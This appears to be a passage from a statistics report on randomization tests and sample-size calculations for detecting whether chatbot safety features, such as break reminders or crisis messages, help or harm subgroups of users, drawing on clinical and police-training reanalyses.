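The random-split results allow a rough estimate of the power of a fairer comparison, the outcome-adjusted test on all the users. With fair coin flips, the random-split test is in effect the outcome-adjusted test on half the users, as the previous section explained. Testing all the users would multiply the expected z-score by 1.41. If the five groups were alike, power would rise from 0.55 to between 0.70 and 0.82, and with more noise from 0.40 to between 0.50 and 0.64. The lower figures are for a threshold of 0.2 in each group and the higher ones for a threshold of 0.04. On this estimate, AdaSplit would still have more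 power, but in the less noisy setting the outcome-adjusted test would achieve more than half of AdaSplit's gain over the plain test without any split.

Some features of the simulated trials also favour AdaSplit. The true effects and the effect model were both linear in the users' characteristics, so the model could match the form of the effects. A real safety measure might harm only users who are both new to the chatbot and active late at night, and a linear model without a term for that combination would predict the effects on them badly. The average effect in the simulations was also as large as the standard deviation of the noise, which makes assignments unusually easy to guess. The six-point rise in help-seeking in the crisis-message example is only about 0.13 standard deviations.

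A family-wise error rate of 0.2 is also lenient, since many companies and regulators would expect 0.05. If the five groups were alike and shared the error rate equally, the stricter limit would reduce AdaSplit's power from 0.96 to about 0.88, or from 0.81 to about 0.62 with more noise.

### The blood-pressure trial

Zhang and Gao also reanalysed a blood-pressure trial, dividing its 8,746 patients into eight groups. AdaSplit rejected the sharp null in two groups, while the other tests rejected it in none.

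This shows that the method can change the conclusions of a real trial with about 1,100 patients per group. The trial result is weaker evidence about power than the simulations, because nobody knows which groups the treatment affected, and two rejections versus none is a small difference. An outcome-adjusted test on all 8,746 patients would have been the most informative comparison here too.

AdaSplit is meant for trials that assign each person independently, which Zheng and Zhang call Bernoulli trials. If a chatbot company randomised by household instead, the analyst would have to move whole households between the two parts of the sample.

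### Looking for harm instead of benefit

The last step of AdaSplit, which matters most for safety, removes users with negative predicted effects from the testing part because they would pull the test statistic down and hide a benefit to the others. This makes sense for a drug company that wants to know whether anyone benefits, but a company that wants to know whether its safety measure harms anyone would be removing the users it is worried about.

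Suppose the testing part contains 1,000 newly flagged users. The break reminder gives 700 of them one more day without distress messages and the other 300 one fewer, so the average effect is a gain of 0.4 days. The outcome has a standard deviation of five days after adjustment. Suppose also that the effect model perfectly sorts the users into those helped and those harmed, and that the analyst tests everyone in each group.

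| Users tested | Direction of the test | Expected z-score | Power at the 5% level |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | Benefit | 1.26 | 35% |
| All 1,000 | Harm | −1.26 | 0.2% |
| The 700 helped | Benefit | 2.65 | 84% |
| The 300 harmed | Harm | 1.73 | 53% |

Removing the harmed users more than doubles the chance of finding the benefit. If the company ran only this test and reported a significant effect among newly flagged users, it might turn the reminder on for all 1,000. The result would not show the harm to the 300.

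To look for harm, the analyst reverses the sign of the outcome and runs the procedure again. Residuals and predicted effects both change sign, so their product and the guesses stay the same. The analyst therefore reveals the same assignments before the last step, provided that the procedure starts from the same set and the models treat the two signs alike. Only the last step differs, because now the users whom the measure seems to help leave the testing part. In the example, this raises the chance of detecting the harm from 0.2% to 53%.

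If the company tests in both directions, at 2.5% each, the power to detect the harm falls to 41%. If it tests five groups in both directions and divides the 5% equally among the ten tests, the power falls to 20%, though Holm's procedure recovers some of this loss. A company that cares only about harm can avoid the extra correction for testing both directions by deciding before the trial to run only the reversed version.

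These figures assume perfect sorting, and real models will often get the sign wrong for small groups. This error reduces the power of both tests. Harmed users whom the model expects to benefit stay in the test for benefit, where they weaken the evidence, and are removed from the test for harm, where the company needs them. Because the guesses tend to confirm the model, the first assignments the analyst reveals should include enough users from each small group to show the direction of the effect. A random first set of 50 from 500 users would include only about five from a group of 50.

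### Whom a rejection describes

A rejection by AdaSplit applies only to the users who stayed in the testing part, because the validity argument assumes the sharp null only for them. The test for benefit could reject even if the group's average effect were negative. In the example, the average would be negative if each of the 300 harmed users lost three days because of the measure instead of one.

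Even the direction of an effect is less secure in AdaSplit than in an ordinary one-sided test. The proof for ordinary tests relies on how the statistic responds to each user's outcome. In AdaSplit, outcomes also decide who stays in the test, so a better outcome for a treated user may change who is tested as well as the statistic. The exact guarantee therefore covers whether there was any effect, while the statistic's direction is reasonable evidence of help or harm without the same proof.

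Estimating the size of the effect from only the retained users is also misleading. In the earlier case of a small constant effect, where the testing part was the half of users with the largest residuals, the difference in means among those users would overstate the true effect by about 86%, because the selection removes people with ordinary outcomes, who make the two arms look alike. An analyst should instead estimate the effect's size from everyone in the group, or from new users.

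The company cannot use the retained users as a target group either, because they were selected partly on their outcomes, and a new user has no outcome yet. It could turn the measure off for everyone with a negative predicted effect, but AdaSplit has not tested the average effect among those people. Chiseling suits this decision better because it tests the average effect in a group defined only by characteristics. However, its guarantee for randomised trials generally requires large samples.

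A rejection also leaves open how far the effect extends within the group. Li and Zhang calculate an upper limit on the size of the largest unaffected set of similar people. The analyst orders users by a characteristic chosen in advance, such as age, and tests the sharp null in every run of, say, 100 neighbouring users. If every test rejects, the analyst concludes that no run of 100 is wholly unaffected. The analyst repeats this for other run sizes, and the limit is the largest size for which at least one test fails to reject. The many overlapping tests need no correction, because the limit is too low only if the test falsely rejects in the largest run that really is unaffected. For a 95% limit, the probability of that is at most 5%.

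They applied the method to an experiment in which about half of some 350 professionals got access to ChatGPT for the second of two writing tasks. They ordered participants by their grade on the first task and found that the largest unaffected run contained at most 25.6% of participants for writing quality and 18.4% for completion time, with 95% confidence for each limit. The runs in which ChatGPT might have had no effect on quality were among people who already wrote well. A company could similarly order newly flagged users by their number of past distress messages. A low limit would show that the measure affects users across most of that range, though some effects could be harmful.

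## Randomization tests with effect models but no split

Zhang and Gao's AdaSplit still can't test the users whose assignments it reveals. Two other methods keep every user in the test. One refits the effect model for each simulated assignment, so the real assignment has no special influence on the statistic. The other fits an effect model without using the assignments.

### Refitting for every simulated assignment

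If a safety measure affects outcomes, knowing who had it should help to predict them. Wenxuan Guo, JungHo Lee and Panos Toulis build a test on this idea in *ML-assisted Randomization Tests for Detecting Treatment Effects in A/B Experiments*:

1. The analyst divides the users into, say, five parts, called folds. For each fold, the analyst fits two models to the other four. The first predicts outcomes from users' characteristics, and the second also uses the assignment.
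2. The analyst uses both models to predict the outcomes in the fold left out. The statistic is $T = \mathrm{CV}_0 - \mathrm{CV}_1$, where $\mathrm{CV}_0$ and $\mathrm{CV}_1$ are the average squared prediction errors of the first and second models over all the folds.
3. The analyst draws a new assignment from the company's rule, refits the models and recalculates $T$. This step is repeated, usually many hundreds of times.
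4. The p-value is the share of assignments, counting the real one, with a $T$ at least as large as the real one.

The test is valid for the same reason as one that uses a difference in means. Fitting the models is part of the calculation that turns outcomes, characteristics and an assignment into one number, and the analyst repeats the whole calculation for each simulated assignment. Guo and colleagues also try several settings for each model and keep the one with the lowest error. That would normally make a model look better than it is, but here the same selection is repeated for every simulated assignment, so the comparison remains fair.

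To test newly flagged users alone, the analyst re-draws only their assignments. The models can still learn from previously flagged users, whose assignments stay fixed.

### Why the test gives no direction

A measure that prevents two distress messages per user improves the predictions exactly as much as one that causes two. Guo and colleagues show this in their analysis of power. Let $\tau(X)$ be the CATE and $e$ the probability of treatment. If the models are flexible enough to learn the truth, knowing the assignments reduces the squared prediction error by

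$$e(1-e)\,\mathbb{E}[\tau(X)^2].$$

The corresponding quantity for the outcome-adjusted test, which compares average residuals between the two arms, is $e(1-e)\,(\mathbb{E}[\tau(X)])^2$. Squaring the effects before averaging removes their signs, so benefits and harms add up instead of canceling.

The break reminder from the earlier example gives 700 users one more day without distress messages and 300 users one fewer, so the average effect is 0.4 and the average squared effect is 1. With fair coin flips, the two quantities are 0.04 for the outcome-adjusted test and 0.25 for the refitting test. The second is larger by a factor of $1 + s^2/m^2$, which is also the gain from perfect weights in a split sample, but here the analyst doesn't have to set aside any users to get it.

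The gain in practice will be smaller. The outcome in that example has a variance of 25, so a perfect model would reduce the prediction error by only 1%, and a model fitted to 1,000 users may not learn such a weak pattern. The formulas also come from upper limits on the chance of missing an effect, which can be far above the actual chance. For example, Guo and colleagues derive a sample-size formula from the limit, and it gives about 7,770 users for a simulated trial whose average effect is ten times the standard deviation of the noise.

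A rejection among newly flagged users does not show whether the measure helped or harmed them, which is a serious limitation for a safety team. Guo and colleagues suggest finding out with an ordinary randomization test on the residuals. That test is based on the average, so it can miss the mixed effects that the refitting test is good at detecting.

### Testing for different effects, and the reported results

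The refitting test can also test the constant-effect null, using the search over possible effects described earlier. For each possible effect, the analyst subtracts that amount from treated users' outcomes and refits the models. If the measure changes every outcome by that amount, the assignments no longer help predict the adjusted outcomes.

Guo and colleagues tried this version on simulated trials of 100 users with five characteristics. When the effect varied linearly with the characteristics, linear models did better than random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees. When the effect jumped at certain thresholds, the test with random forests had the most power of all the randomization tests compared, including the earlier ones by Ding, Feller and Miratrix. Each power estimate comes from only 100 simulated trials, so small differences between methods could easily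 be due to chance.

In other simulations, with 200 users and a constant effect, the random-forest version beat a difference in means and a linear regression whenever outcomes depended nonlinearly on users' characteristics. This is weak evidence for the effect model, because the effect did not vary between users. The advantage must come from better predictions of outcomes, which an assignment-free adjustment with random forests could also provide, but the simulations did not include that adjustment.

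### The cost of refitting

With 1,000 simulated assignments and five folds, one test requires about 5,000 fits of the second model. The first model ignores the assignments, so the analyst fits it only once per fold. If a company tests 200 groups with 3,999 simulated assignments each, the minimum explained in an earlier section, it needs about four million fits. At one second per fit, they would take 46 days on one processor, or a little over an hour on 1,000. Testing 50 possible values of a constant effect would multiply the work by 50.

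Guo and colleagues report that the simulations for each of their figures took about 15 hours on 16 processors. Each figure covers many simulated trials, so a single test on a small group is feasible, but computing time becomes a problem with large models or many groups. Imai and Li similarly say that refitting complex models over many sample splits takes too much computation to be practical.

Large-sample tests can avoid the repeated fitting. Lapenta, Strittmatter and Vergara Merino (2026), in *A Machine-Learning-Compatible Omnibus Test for Treatment Effect Heterogeneity*, simulate the null distribution without re-estimating the models each time, but their guarantee holds only as the sample grows. Yu splits the sample because, when effects don't vary, the large-sample variance of a variance-based statistic computed on the full sample collapses and the usual normal approximation fails. Refitting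 avoids this problem because it estimates the statistic's null distribution directly from simulated assignments.

### Learning the size of effects from the spread of outcomes

Zheng and Zhang fit the effect model only once. Their method needs several outcomes per user, such as weekly counts of distress messages, and a measure that reaches users at different times. If the measure has a large effect, similar users' outcomes differ more while only some of them have it. The analyst can see this spread without knowing who has it.

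In the simplest case, the effect on users with characteristics $x$ is the same in every week after they get the measure. Let $D_t$ be 1 if a user has the measure in week $t$ and 0 otherwise, and let $p_t$ be the probability that $D_t = 1$. The outcome is

$$Y_t = \mu_{0,t}(x) + D_t\,\tau(x) + \varepsilon_t,$$

where $\mu_{0,t}(x)$ is the expected outcome without the measure and $\varepsilon_t$ is noise that averages zero whatever the assignment. Averaged over users with and without the measure, the expected outcome is $\mu_{0,t}(x) + p_t\,\tau(x)$. Subtracting it leaves the residual

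$$R_t = (D_t - p_t)\,\tau(x) + \varepsilon_t.$$

The first term has mean zero, and $D_t$ has variance $p_t(1-p_t)$. When the analyst squares the residual and averages, the cross term vanishes, so

$$\mathbb{E}[R_t^2 \mid x] = \tau(x)^2\,p_t(1-p_t) + \sigma^2(x),$$

where $\sigma^2(x)$ is the variance of the noise. One week isn't enough to separate the two terms. If the noise variance stays the same, comparing weeks $t$ and $s$ removes it:

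$$\tau(x)^2 = \frac{\mathbb{E}[R_t^2 \mid x] - \mathbb{E}[R_s^2 \mid x]}{p_t(1-p_t) - p_s(1-p_s)}.$$

The table shows the expected variance during an invented six-week rollout of a break reminder to two kinds of user, with a noise variance of 25.

| Week | Users with the reminder | $p_t(1-p_t)$ | Variance if the effect is 4 messages | Variance if the effect is 1 message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0 | 25.0 | 25.0 |
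| 2 | 10% | 0.09 | 26.4 | 25.1 |
| 3 | 25% | 0.19 | 28.0 | 25.2 |
| 4 | 50% | 0.25 | 29.0 | 25.3 |
| 5 | 75% | 0.19 | 28.0 | 25.2 |
| 6 | 90% | 0.09 | 26.4 | 25.1 |

Comparing weeks 1 and 4 for the first kind of user gives a squared effect of $(29 - 25)/0.25 = 16$, so the effect is either +4 or −4.

Small effects are hard to detect this way. If the noise is normal and independent from week to week, the analyst needs about 700 users of one kind for the rise from 25 to 29 to be twice its standard error. For an effect of one message, the analyst needs about 160,000. An ordinary comparison of two equal arms would need only about 400 users to estimate the one-message effect equally well.

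When the effect changes with time since the start, Zheng and Zhang instead multiply residuals from different weeks. These products contain products of the effects at different delays. Under further conditions, those determine the whole sequence of effects, except that the signs of all the effects could be reversed together.

### Choosing the sign for each candidate assignment

The test still needs a sign for each user's effect. Zheng and Zhang choose the sign again for every candidate assignment, real or simulated, taking whichever fits the user's outcomes better. Choosing it only once, using the real assignments, would cause too many false alarms.

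Suppose a third of users get a measure in week 2, a third get it in week 3 and a third never get it. For one user, the estimated size of the effect from the fitted model is 3 messages, and the residuals are 0, −2 and −1. For each possible start week, the analyst calculates the residuals that effects of +3 and −3 would produce and keeps whichever set is closer to the user's actual residuals.

| Candidate start | Better sign | Expected residuals in weeks 2 and 3 | Squared error | Score |
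|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week 2 | −3 | −2, −1 | 0 | 18 |
| Week 3 | +3 | −1, +1 | 5 | −3 |
| Never | +3 | −1, −2 | 2 | 0 |

The score measures how much the effect improves the prediction in the weeks when the candidate assignment has the measure on. Under a week-2 start, the model without the effect is off by three messages in both weeks and the model with it is exactly right, so the score is 3² + 3² = 18. The test adds up the scores over all users, with weights that depend on the delay, and compares the total with the totals from simulated rollouts. Each user has only a few possible starts, so the analyst can calculate every score in advance and never has to refit a model.

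The better-fitting sign is often wrong. If the noise in this example is normal and independent with a standard deviation of 3, the rule picks the wrong sign for 23% of users who actually start in week 2 and 32% of those who start in week 3. Errors are less common for early starters because more of their outcomes come after the start. Wrong signs weaken the test but don't raise its false-alarm rate, because the test applies the same rule to real and simulated assignments.

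The test's power depends largely on the staggered start. If half the users instead got the measure in the same week and the other half never did, the residuals of treated users would shift by half the effect in one direction and those of untreated users by the same amount in the other. With the sign free to vary, both assignments would fit each user equally well, and with symmetric noise the test would have no power, however large the effect.

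This test gives no direction either. Reversing the sign of every residual reverses every chosen effect and leaves the scores unchanged.

### Assumptions for validity and for power

Most of the assumptions concern how well the model estimates effects, so breaking them costs power without causing false alarms.

| Assumption | Needed for a valid p-value? | Needed for a good effect model? |
|---|---|---|
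| The analyst re-draws start weeks by the rule the company really used | Yes | Yes |
| One user's outcome does not depend on another's start week | Yes, when testing a group | Yes |
| Users do not react before they get the measure | Yes | Yes |
| The effect adds to the expected outcome and depends on time since the start, not on the calendar week | No | Yes |
| The effect and the noise variance stay the same from week to week | No | Yes, for the method based on variances |
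| Noise in different weeks is uncorrelated | No | Yes, for the method based on products |

The last assumption is doubtful for chatbot users, since someone who has a bad week is likely to have another. The variance method allows for that, but events such as an exam season could widen the spread of outcomes, and the wider spread could be mistaken for an effect.

The variance method has a particular problem with yes-or-no outcomes, because their variance adds no information beyond the average. If 30% of a group seek help in a given week, the variance is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, whatever the measure did to individual users.

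Because the model ignores assignments, the analyst can also use it to look for groups. Zheng and Zhang point out that a search using only user characteristics and estimates that ignore assignments would have picked the same group even if the start weeks within it had been different. The analyst can therefore find a group and test it on the same users, which an ordinary search does not allow.

### Power when effects cancel out

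Zheng and Zhang prove that in large trials where individual effects are small and average almost zero, the outcome-adjusted test detects variation in the effects no more often than its false-alarm rate, while the sign-choosing test can still detect it. But because the sign-choosing test isn't given the correct signs, the number of users it needs grows faster as effects shrink. If effects were half as large, it would need 16 times as many users for the same power, compared with four times as many for a test given the correct signs.

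When the effect is small and in the same direction for everyone, the outcome-adjusted test should do better than the sign-choosing test, because it is designed to detect a shared direction and the sign-choosing test doesn't use that information. A company that doesn't know which pattern to expect could run both tests and correct for the number of tests.

The simulations mostly represent the first pattern. Zheng and Zhang simulated rollouts over five periods with 100 to 500 users, 30% of whom never got the treatment. They compared their test with an unadjusted test, an outcome-adjusted test and a test that used half the sample to fit an effect model. All four had false-alarm rates close to the intended 10%, and the new test had the most power at every sample size. It also did best when they tested five subgroups separately. But in the setting where effects stayed constant over time, the treatment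 raised outcomes for 53% of users and lowered them for the rest. A typical effect was about 0.8 standard deviations of the noise in size, but the average effect was only about 0.05, so the outcome-adjusted test had little to detect.

The new test also did best in simulations of an ordinary trial with a common start date, two measurements before it and four after. Zheng and Zhang treated 40% of users in these simulations, which avoids the problem with an even split. The effects again largely cancelled out, with an average a fifth of their standard deviation.

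In another experiment, they fitted the unsigned model to 25,600 simulated users, then revealed the assignments of between 25 and 3,200 of them to learn the signs. When few assignments were revealed, this method estimated effects much more accurately than a standard learner that had to find both size and sign. A company might therefore set aside a small fitting part just to learn the signs, and test the remaining users with a model that predicts direction. However, the experiment's conditions were very favourable, because the effects were around ten times the standard deviation of the noise.

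### The Chicago police training programme

Between January 2012 and March 2016, 8,480 Chicago police officers took a one-day course on listening to civilians and explaining police decisions. They took it in successive groups, much like a gradual rollout. An early study found that training reduced complaints and use of force. A later reanalysis still found less use of force, but its results for complaints were compatible with no effect.

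Zheng and Zhang analysed quarterly records for the 3,504 officers appointed in 2000 or later. They tested 15 sharp nulls, one for each of three outcomes (all complaints, complaints that were upheld or settled, and use of force) in each of five racial and ethnic groups. At the 0.10 level, their test rejected two of the nulls, both for White officers, and the other tests rejected none.

| Test | Upheld or settled complaints, White officers | Use of force, White officers |
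|---|---|---|
| Unadjusted | 0.352 | 0.880 |
| Outcome-adjusted | 0.219 | 0.793 |
| Half the sample used for fitting | 0.830 | 0.195 |
| Sign-choosing | 0.003 | 0.015 |

If training had affected nobody, about 1.5 of 15 tests would reject at this level by chance, so two rejections are not many. A Bonferroni correction, which divides the 0.10 equally among the tests, sets a threshold of 0.0067, and only the p-value for complaints is below it. That p-value doesn't show whether training raised or lowered complaints.

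Zheng and Zhang also tested whether training had an effect one quarter later in each of six early cohorts. At the 0.10 level, their test rejected six of these 18 nulls, the outcome-adjusted and unadjusted tests rejected three each, and the split-sample test rejected none. With Holm's procedure at the same level, their test rejected three, the outcome-adjusted and unadjusted tests two each, and the split-sample test none.

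Even this comparison favors the new test, because the outcome-adjusted and unadjusted tests are one-sided as Zheng and Zhang define them. In three of the 18 cases, the outcome-adjusted p-value was above 0.98, a sign of an unusually large difference in the other direction. A two-sided version of the outcome-adjusted test would have rejected about six null hypotheses, as many as the new test.

All the p-values also depend on Zheng and Zhang's assumption that the order in which officers were trained was as good as random. The training dates are not known to have been assigned by lot. If commanders first sent officers from certain districts, or those with many complaints, the simulated rollouts would not represent what could have happened. A small p-value might then reflect differences that existed between cohorts before the training.

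### A gradual chatbot rollout as a randomised trial

A chatbot company could avoid that doubt because it controls who gets a feature and when. If it already planned to introduce a break reminder over six weeks, it could choose each account's start week at random, track weekly distress messages from before any account gets the reminder, and leave some accounts without it until the trial ends. For Zheng and Zhang's main design, it would fix the number of accounts starting each week and choose at random among all assignments with those numbers.

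The start week has to be random. A rollout doesn't qualify if it begins with employees, paying subscribers or whoever installs the latest app first, even if it reaches a planned share of users each week. If the company wants to move faster in some countries, it can randomise start weeks within each country and re-draw them the same way.

The pace of the rollout also matters, because a feature that goes from 1% of users to everyone within a day leaves almost no period in which some users have it and similar users don't. The company learns most about effect sizes by comparing weeks when about half of users have the feature with weeks when almost nobody or almost everybody does.

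The company would need to record:

- the randomisation rule, including the number of accounts due to start each week and any pauses or changes;
- the start week assigned to each account, even if the user updated the app later or never saw a reminder;
- each user's characteristics before the rollout;
- the outcome for every enrolled account in every week, measured the same way with the feature on or off.

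The last item includes users who stop using the chatbot. If the reminder drives some people away and the company drops them from the data, the remaining users in each cohort are no longer comparable. A count of zero distress messages from someone who has left is also ambiguous, so the company should record departures as a separate outcome.

The crisis message fits this design less well than the break reminder, because its trial gives only one yes-or-no outcome per user. The refitting test can use such data, but the sign-choosing test requires a repeated outcome that can take many values. Even for the break reminder, effects that carry over between weeks or a model update during the rollout could distort the results.

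## How many users are needed to detect a rare harm in a small group

Few users have the outcomes that a crisis message is meant to prevent, which limits what any of these tests can detect. Suppose half of a group of 10,000 flagged users get the message, and it reduces the share whose conversations show explicit suicidal planning in the following month from 2.0% to 1.5%. That is about 100 users in the half without the message and 75 in the half with it.

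### A fall from 2.0% to 1.5%

The standard error of the difference between the two rates is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.02 \times 0.98}{5{,}000} + \frac{0.015 \times 0.985}{5{,}000}} \approx 0.0026,$$

or 0.26 percentage points. The true effect of half a point is 1.907 standard errors. A one-sided test at the 5% level requires 1.645, so its power is

$$\Phi(1.907 - 1.645) \approx 60\%.$$

If the company keeps only half the group for testing, the expected z-score falls to 1.35 and the power to 38%, unless the effect model offsets the loss. If it tests ten groups and divides the 5% significance level equally among them, each test needs a z-score of at least 2.576. The power is then 25% with the whole group and 11% with half of it.

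For 80% power, the expected z-score must again be 0.842 above the threshold, so a single test of the whole group needs

$$10{,}000 \times \left(\frac{1.645 + 0.842}{1.907}\right)^2 \approx 17{,}000 \text{ users}.$$

The table also covers a harmful message that raises the rate from 2.0% to 2.5%. The sizes are for each group and include the users set aside for fitting.

| Test | Power, fall to 1.5% | Users for 80% power | Power, rise to 2.5% | Users for 80% power |
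|---|---|---|---|---|
| One group, everyone tested | 60% | 17,000 | 52% | 21,800 |
| One group, half tested | 38% | 34,000 | 33% | 43,500 |
| Ten groups, everyone tested | 25% | 32,100 | 19% | 41,100 |
| Ten groups, half tested | 11% | 64,200 | 8% | 82,200 |

The harm is harder to detect than an equal benefit because a higher rate varies more by chance. A larger trial also exposes more people to the harm. In a trial of 21,800 users, the harmful message would cause about 54 extra cases. A trial that set aside half its users for fitting would need 43,500 users, and the message would cause about 109 extra cases.

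Adjusting for users' characteristics would reduce these sample sizes, but probably not by much. A model that explained 10% of the variance in the outcome would cut the number of users needed by 10%, and rare yes-or-no outcomes are hard to predict even that well.

### Outcomes in one or two users per thousand

Across a chatbot's whole user base, a 2% rate of such an outcome would be very high. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives these estimates:

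| Signs in the conversation | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Expected among 10,000 weekly users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 15 |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 15 |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 7 |

The message figure for suicide is broader than the user figure because it includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts. Some users appear in more than one row, so the shares can't be added up. OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can change such low figures considerably. The figures were still in use a year later. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (November 2026), a study of people who turn to chatbots for emotional support, cites the 0.15% for suicidal planning. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) calls high-risk cases rare but gives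 no new estimate.

Suppose a company tests a break reminder on ordinary users and measures whether they show heightened attachment in a given week. If the reminder raises the rate by a quarter, from 0.15% to about 0.19%, a group of 10,000 split evenly would have about nine cases among users with the reminder and seven or eight among those without it. The formula gives a power of 12%, or 9% if the company tests only half the group. If it tests ten groups, the power is below 2% either way. The next table shows how many users each group needs for 80% power.

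| Rise in the weekly rate | One group, everyone tested | Ten groups, half tested |
|---|---|---|
| By a quarter | 296,000 | 1,119,000 |
| By half | 82,000 | 311,000 |
| Doubling | 25,000 | 93,000 |

A trial's power to detect a rare harm depends mostly on the number of bad outcomes. To detect a 25% relative increase in one group, a trial needs roughly 220 cases in the untreated arm, which would take 11,000 users at a rate of 2% or 148,000 at 0.15%. A company can therefore gain power by choosing a group with a higher rate. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites studies that link heavy use to signs of emotional dependence. If the average rate were 0.15% and heavy users had ten times that rate, detecting a 25% increase would take about 29,000 heavy users across both arms, instead of 296,000 average users.

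### Comparing two groups takes four times as many users

To show that the message works better in one group than another, the company has to compare two effects, each with its own error. Let $N$ be the total number of users, half of them treated, and $\sigma^2$ the variance of the outcome. The overall effect is a difference between two averages of $N/2$ users each, so its variance is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{N/2} + \frac{\sigma^2}{N/2} = \frac{4\sigma^2}{N}.$$

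If $N$ users are split into two equal groups, the estimated effect in each group has variance $8\sigma^2/N$. The difference between the two estimates has variance $16\sigma^2/N$, four times that of the estimated overall effect, so detecting a difference as large as the overall effect requires four times as many users. Brookes, Whitely and colleagues (2004), in *Subgroup analyses in randomized trials*, found that a trial with 80% power to detect the overall effect had only 29% power to detect a difference of that size.

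In the crisis-message example, suppose the rate falls by 0.75 points in one group and 0.25 in the other. The overall fall and the difference between the groups are both half a point, but detecting the overall fall takes 17,000 users and detecting the difference takes 68,000.

Unequal groups require more users. If a fraction $q$ of users are in the smaller group, the multiplier is $1/[q(1-q)]$, which is 4 for equal groups, 6.25 when the smaller group has a fifth of the users and 101 when it has a hundredth. A company that planned for equal groups but had only a fifth of its users in the smaller group would need 56% more users than it had enrolled. *Impact of misspecifying the distribution of a prognostic factor on power* examines this kind of planning error in clinical trials.

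A difference in effect between two groups is easier to detect when the effects go in opposite directions. If the message lowers the rate from 2.0% to 1.5% in one group of 10,000 and raises it from 2.0% to 2.5% in another of the same size, the effects differ by one percentage point. A one-sided test of that difference has 81% power, compared with 60% for a test of the benefit alone and 52% for a test of the harm alone.

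### Users who never trigger the measure

The calculations so far assume that every user with the message turned on would see it. If the company instead analyses all accounts in a group, and only one user in ten ever triggers the message, an effect of half a percentage point among those users becomes 0.05 points across the group. The required sample size is inversely proportional to the square of the effect, so it rises about a hundredfold. If the rate of the bad outcome without the message is 2% both for users who would trigger it and for those who wouldn't, the exact figure is 1.9 million users instead of 17,000. For a message that only 0.15% of users trigger, the required sample would grow by a factor of over 400,000.

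Testing only users who trigger the measure, and users in the untreated arm who would have triggered it, avoids much of this increase in sample size. If one account in ten triggers the measure, the company has to enrol 170,000 accounts to get the 17,000 the test needs. That is ten times the number needed if everyone triggered it, but a tenth or less of the number needed for the diluted test. The company must be able to identify these users in the same way in both arms, and failing to do so is a common source of error in live trials.

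Chen, Liu and Xu (2018), in *Automatic Detection and Diagnosis of Biased Online Experiments*, analyse this loss at LinkedIn. Let $k$ be the number of users enrolled for each one who triggers the feature, and $r_\sigma$ the variance among all users divided by the variance among those who trigger it. For small effects, their derivation implies that including everyone multiplies the z-score by about

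$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{k\,r_\sigma}}.$$

(This version follows from the paper's formulas for the effect and the variance. The paper's final formula leaves $k$ outside the square root, which overstates the loss.) With $k = 10$ and equal variances, the z-score falls by 68%, so the diluted test must enrol ten times as many users as the triggered one.

The loss nearly disappears if only users who trigger the measure can have the outcome, because everyone else has a value of exactly zero and adds almost no noise. Chen and colleagues give the example of profile views in a test that starts when someone opens a profile page. If only the one user in ten who triggers the measure can have the bad outcome, the group-wide rate falls from 0.2% to 0.15%, and the company needs to enrol about 173,000 accounts instead of 170,000.

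A company may still want the effect on the whole group, for example to compare the message with other features. *Zero to Hero* (2021) explains that it is more precise to estimate the effect among users who trigger the feature and multiply it by the share of users who do. *Some Statistical and Data Challenges When Building Early-Stage Digital Experimentation and Measurement* (2024) notes that a company sometimes has to include everyone because it doesn't know who qualifies.

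Restricting the test to these users can also shrink a small group. *Addressing Hidden Imperfections in Online Experimentation* (2022) gives an example with two groups in a ratio of 1:2. If 10% of the smaller group and 50% of the larger one trigger a feature, the ratio among those who trigger it is 1:10.

False positives also dilute the effect, and this restriction doesn't remove them, because wrongly flagged users also trigger the message. OpenAI compares its detection problem to screening for a rare disease, where even an accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. Suppose 15 users in 10,000 are at risk, and a classifier finds all of them but wrongly flags one in 200 of the rest. Only 23% of flagged users are at risk. If the message affects only at-risk users, and the outcome varies equally in both groups, the company needs about 19 times as many flagged users to detect the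 effect as it would with a perfect classifier.

### When an exact test gives a different answer

The power calculations use the normal approximation, which works well when a group has a hundred or more bad outcomes and the arms are equal in size. With fewer bad outcomes, an exact test can reach a different conclusion. If the measure does nothing and the arms are equal, each bad outcome is equally likely to be in either arm, so three bad outcomes will all be in the treated arm one time in eight. The normal approximation gives that result a p-value of 0.04, which would count as an alarm.

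The table compares one-sided p-values for harm in a group of 10,000.

| Users with the measure | Bad outcomes with it | Bad outcomes without it | Normal approximation | Exact test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 100 | 75 | 0.028 | 0.034 |
| 5,000 | 8 | 2 | 0.029 | 0.055 |
| 5,000 | 3 | 0 | 0.042 | 0.125 |
| 1,000 | 6 | 14 | 0.0014 | 0.011 |

The last row has the largest proportional gap. Companies often give a new feature to a small share of users first, and the distribution of a rare outcome in a small arm is strongly skewed. With ten groups and a threshold of 0.005, the result in this row would be significant under the approximation but not under the exact test.

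The exact test's guarantee comes with some loss of power. Its power is about 57% instead of 60% for the fall from 2.0% to 1.5%, and about 8% instead of 12% for the rise of a quarter in an outcome with a 0.15% rate. With equal arms, it can't give a significant result at the 5% level unless a group has at least five bad outcomes, or at least eight when the company tests ten groups. If 10,000 users were split evenly, the testing part would have about eight cases of heightened attachment, so a test at the stricter level could give a significant result only if nearly all of them were in one arm.

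### Does a huge user base make splitting free?

Chatbots have far more users than any clinical trial has participants. Suppose a product has a billion weekly users and the company wants to test the break reminder in ten age bands of 100 million each. With an even split and a correction for ten tests, it needs 1.1 million users per band to detect a 25% rise in heightened attachment. The company could set aside half of its users and still have far more than it needs. Sample size is therefore not a problem for large groups defined by something the company already records.

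Small effects are harder for this design to detect. *Improving precision of A/B experiments using trigger intensity* (2024) reports that effects in industry trials are usually small and that the results are often statistically insignificant. If the reminder raised the rate of heightened attachment by a fortieth instead of a quarter, the same design would need about 100 million users per band.

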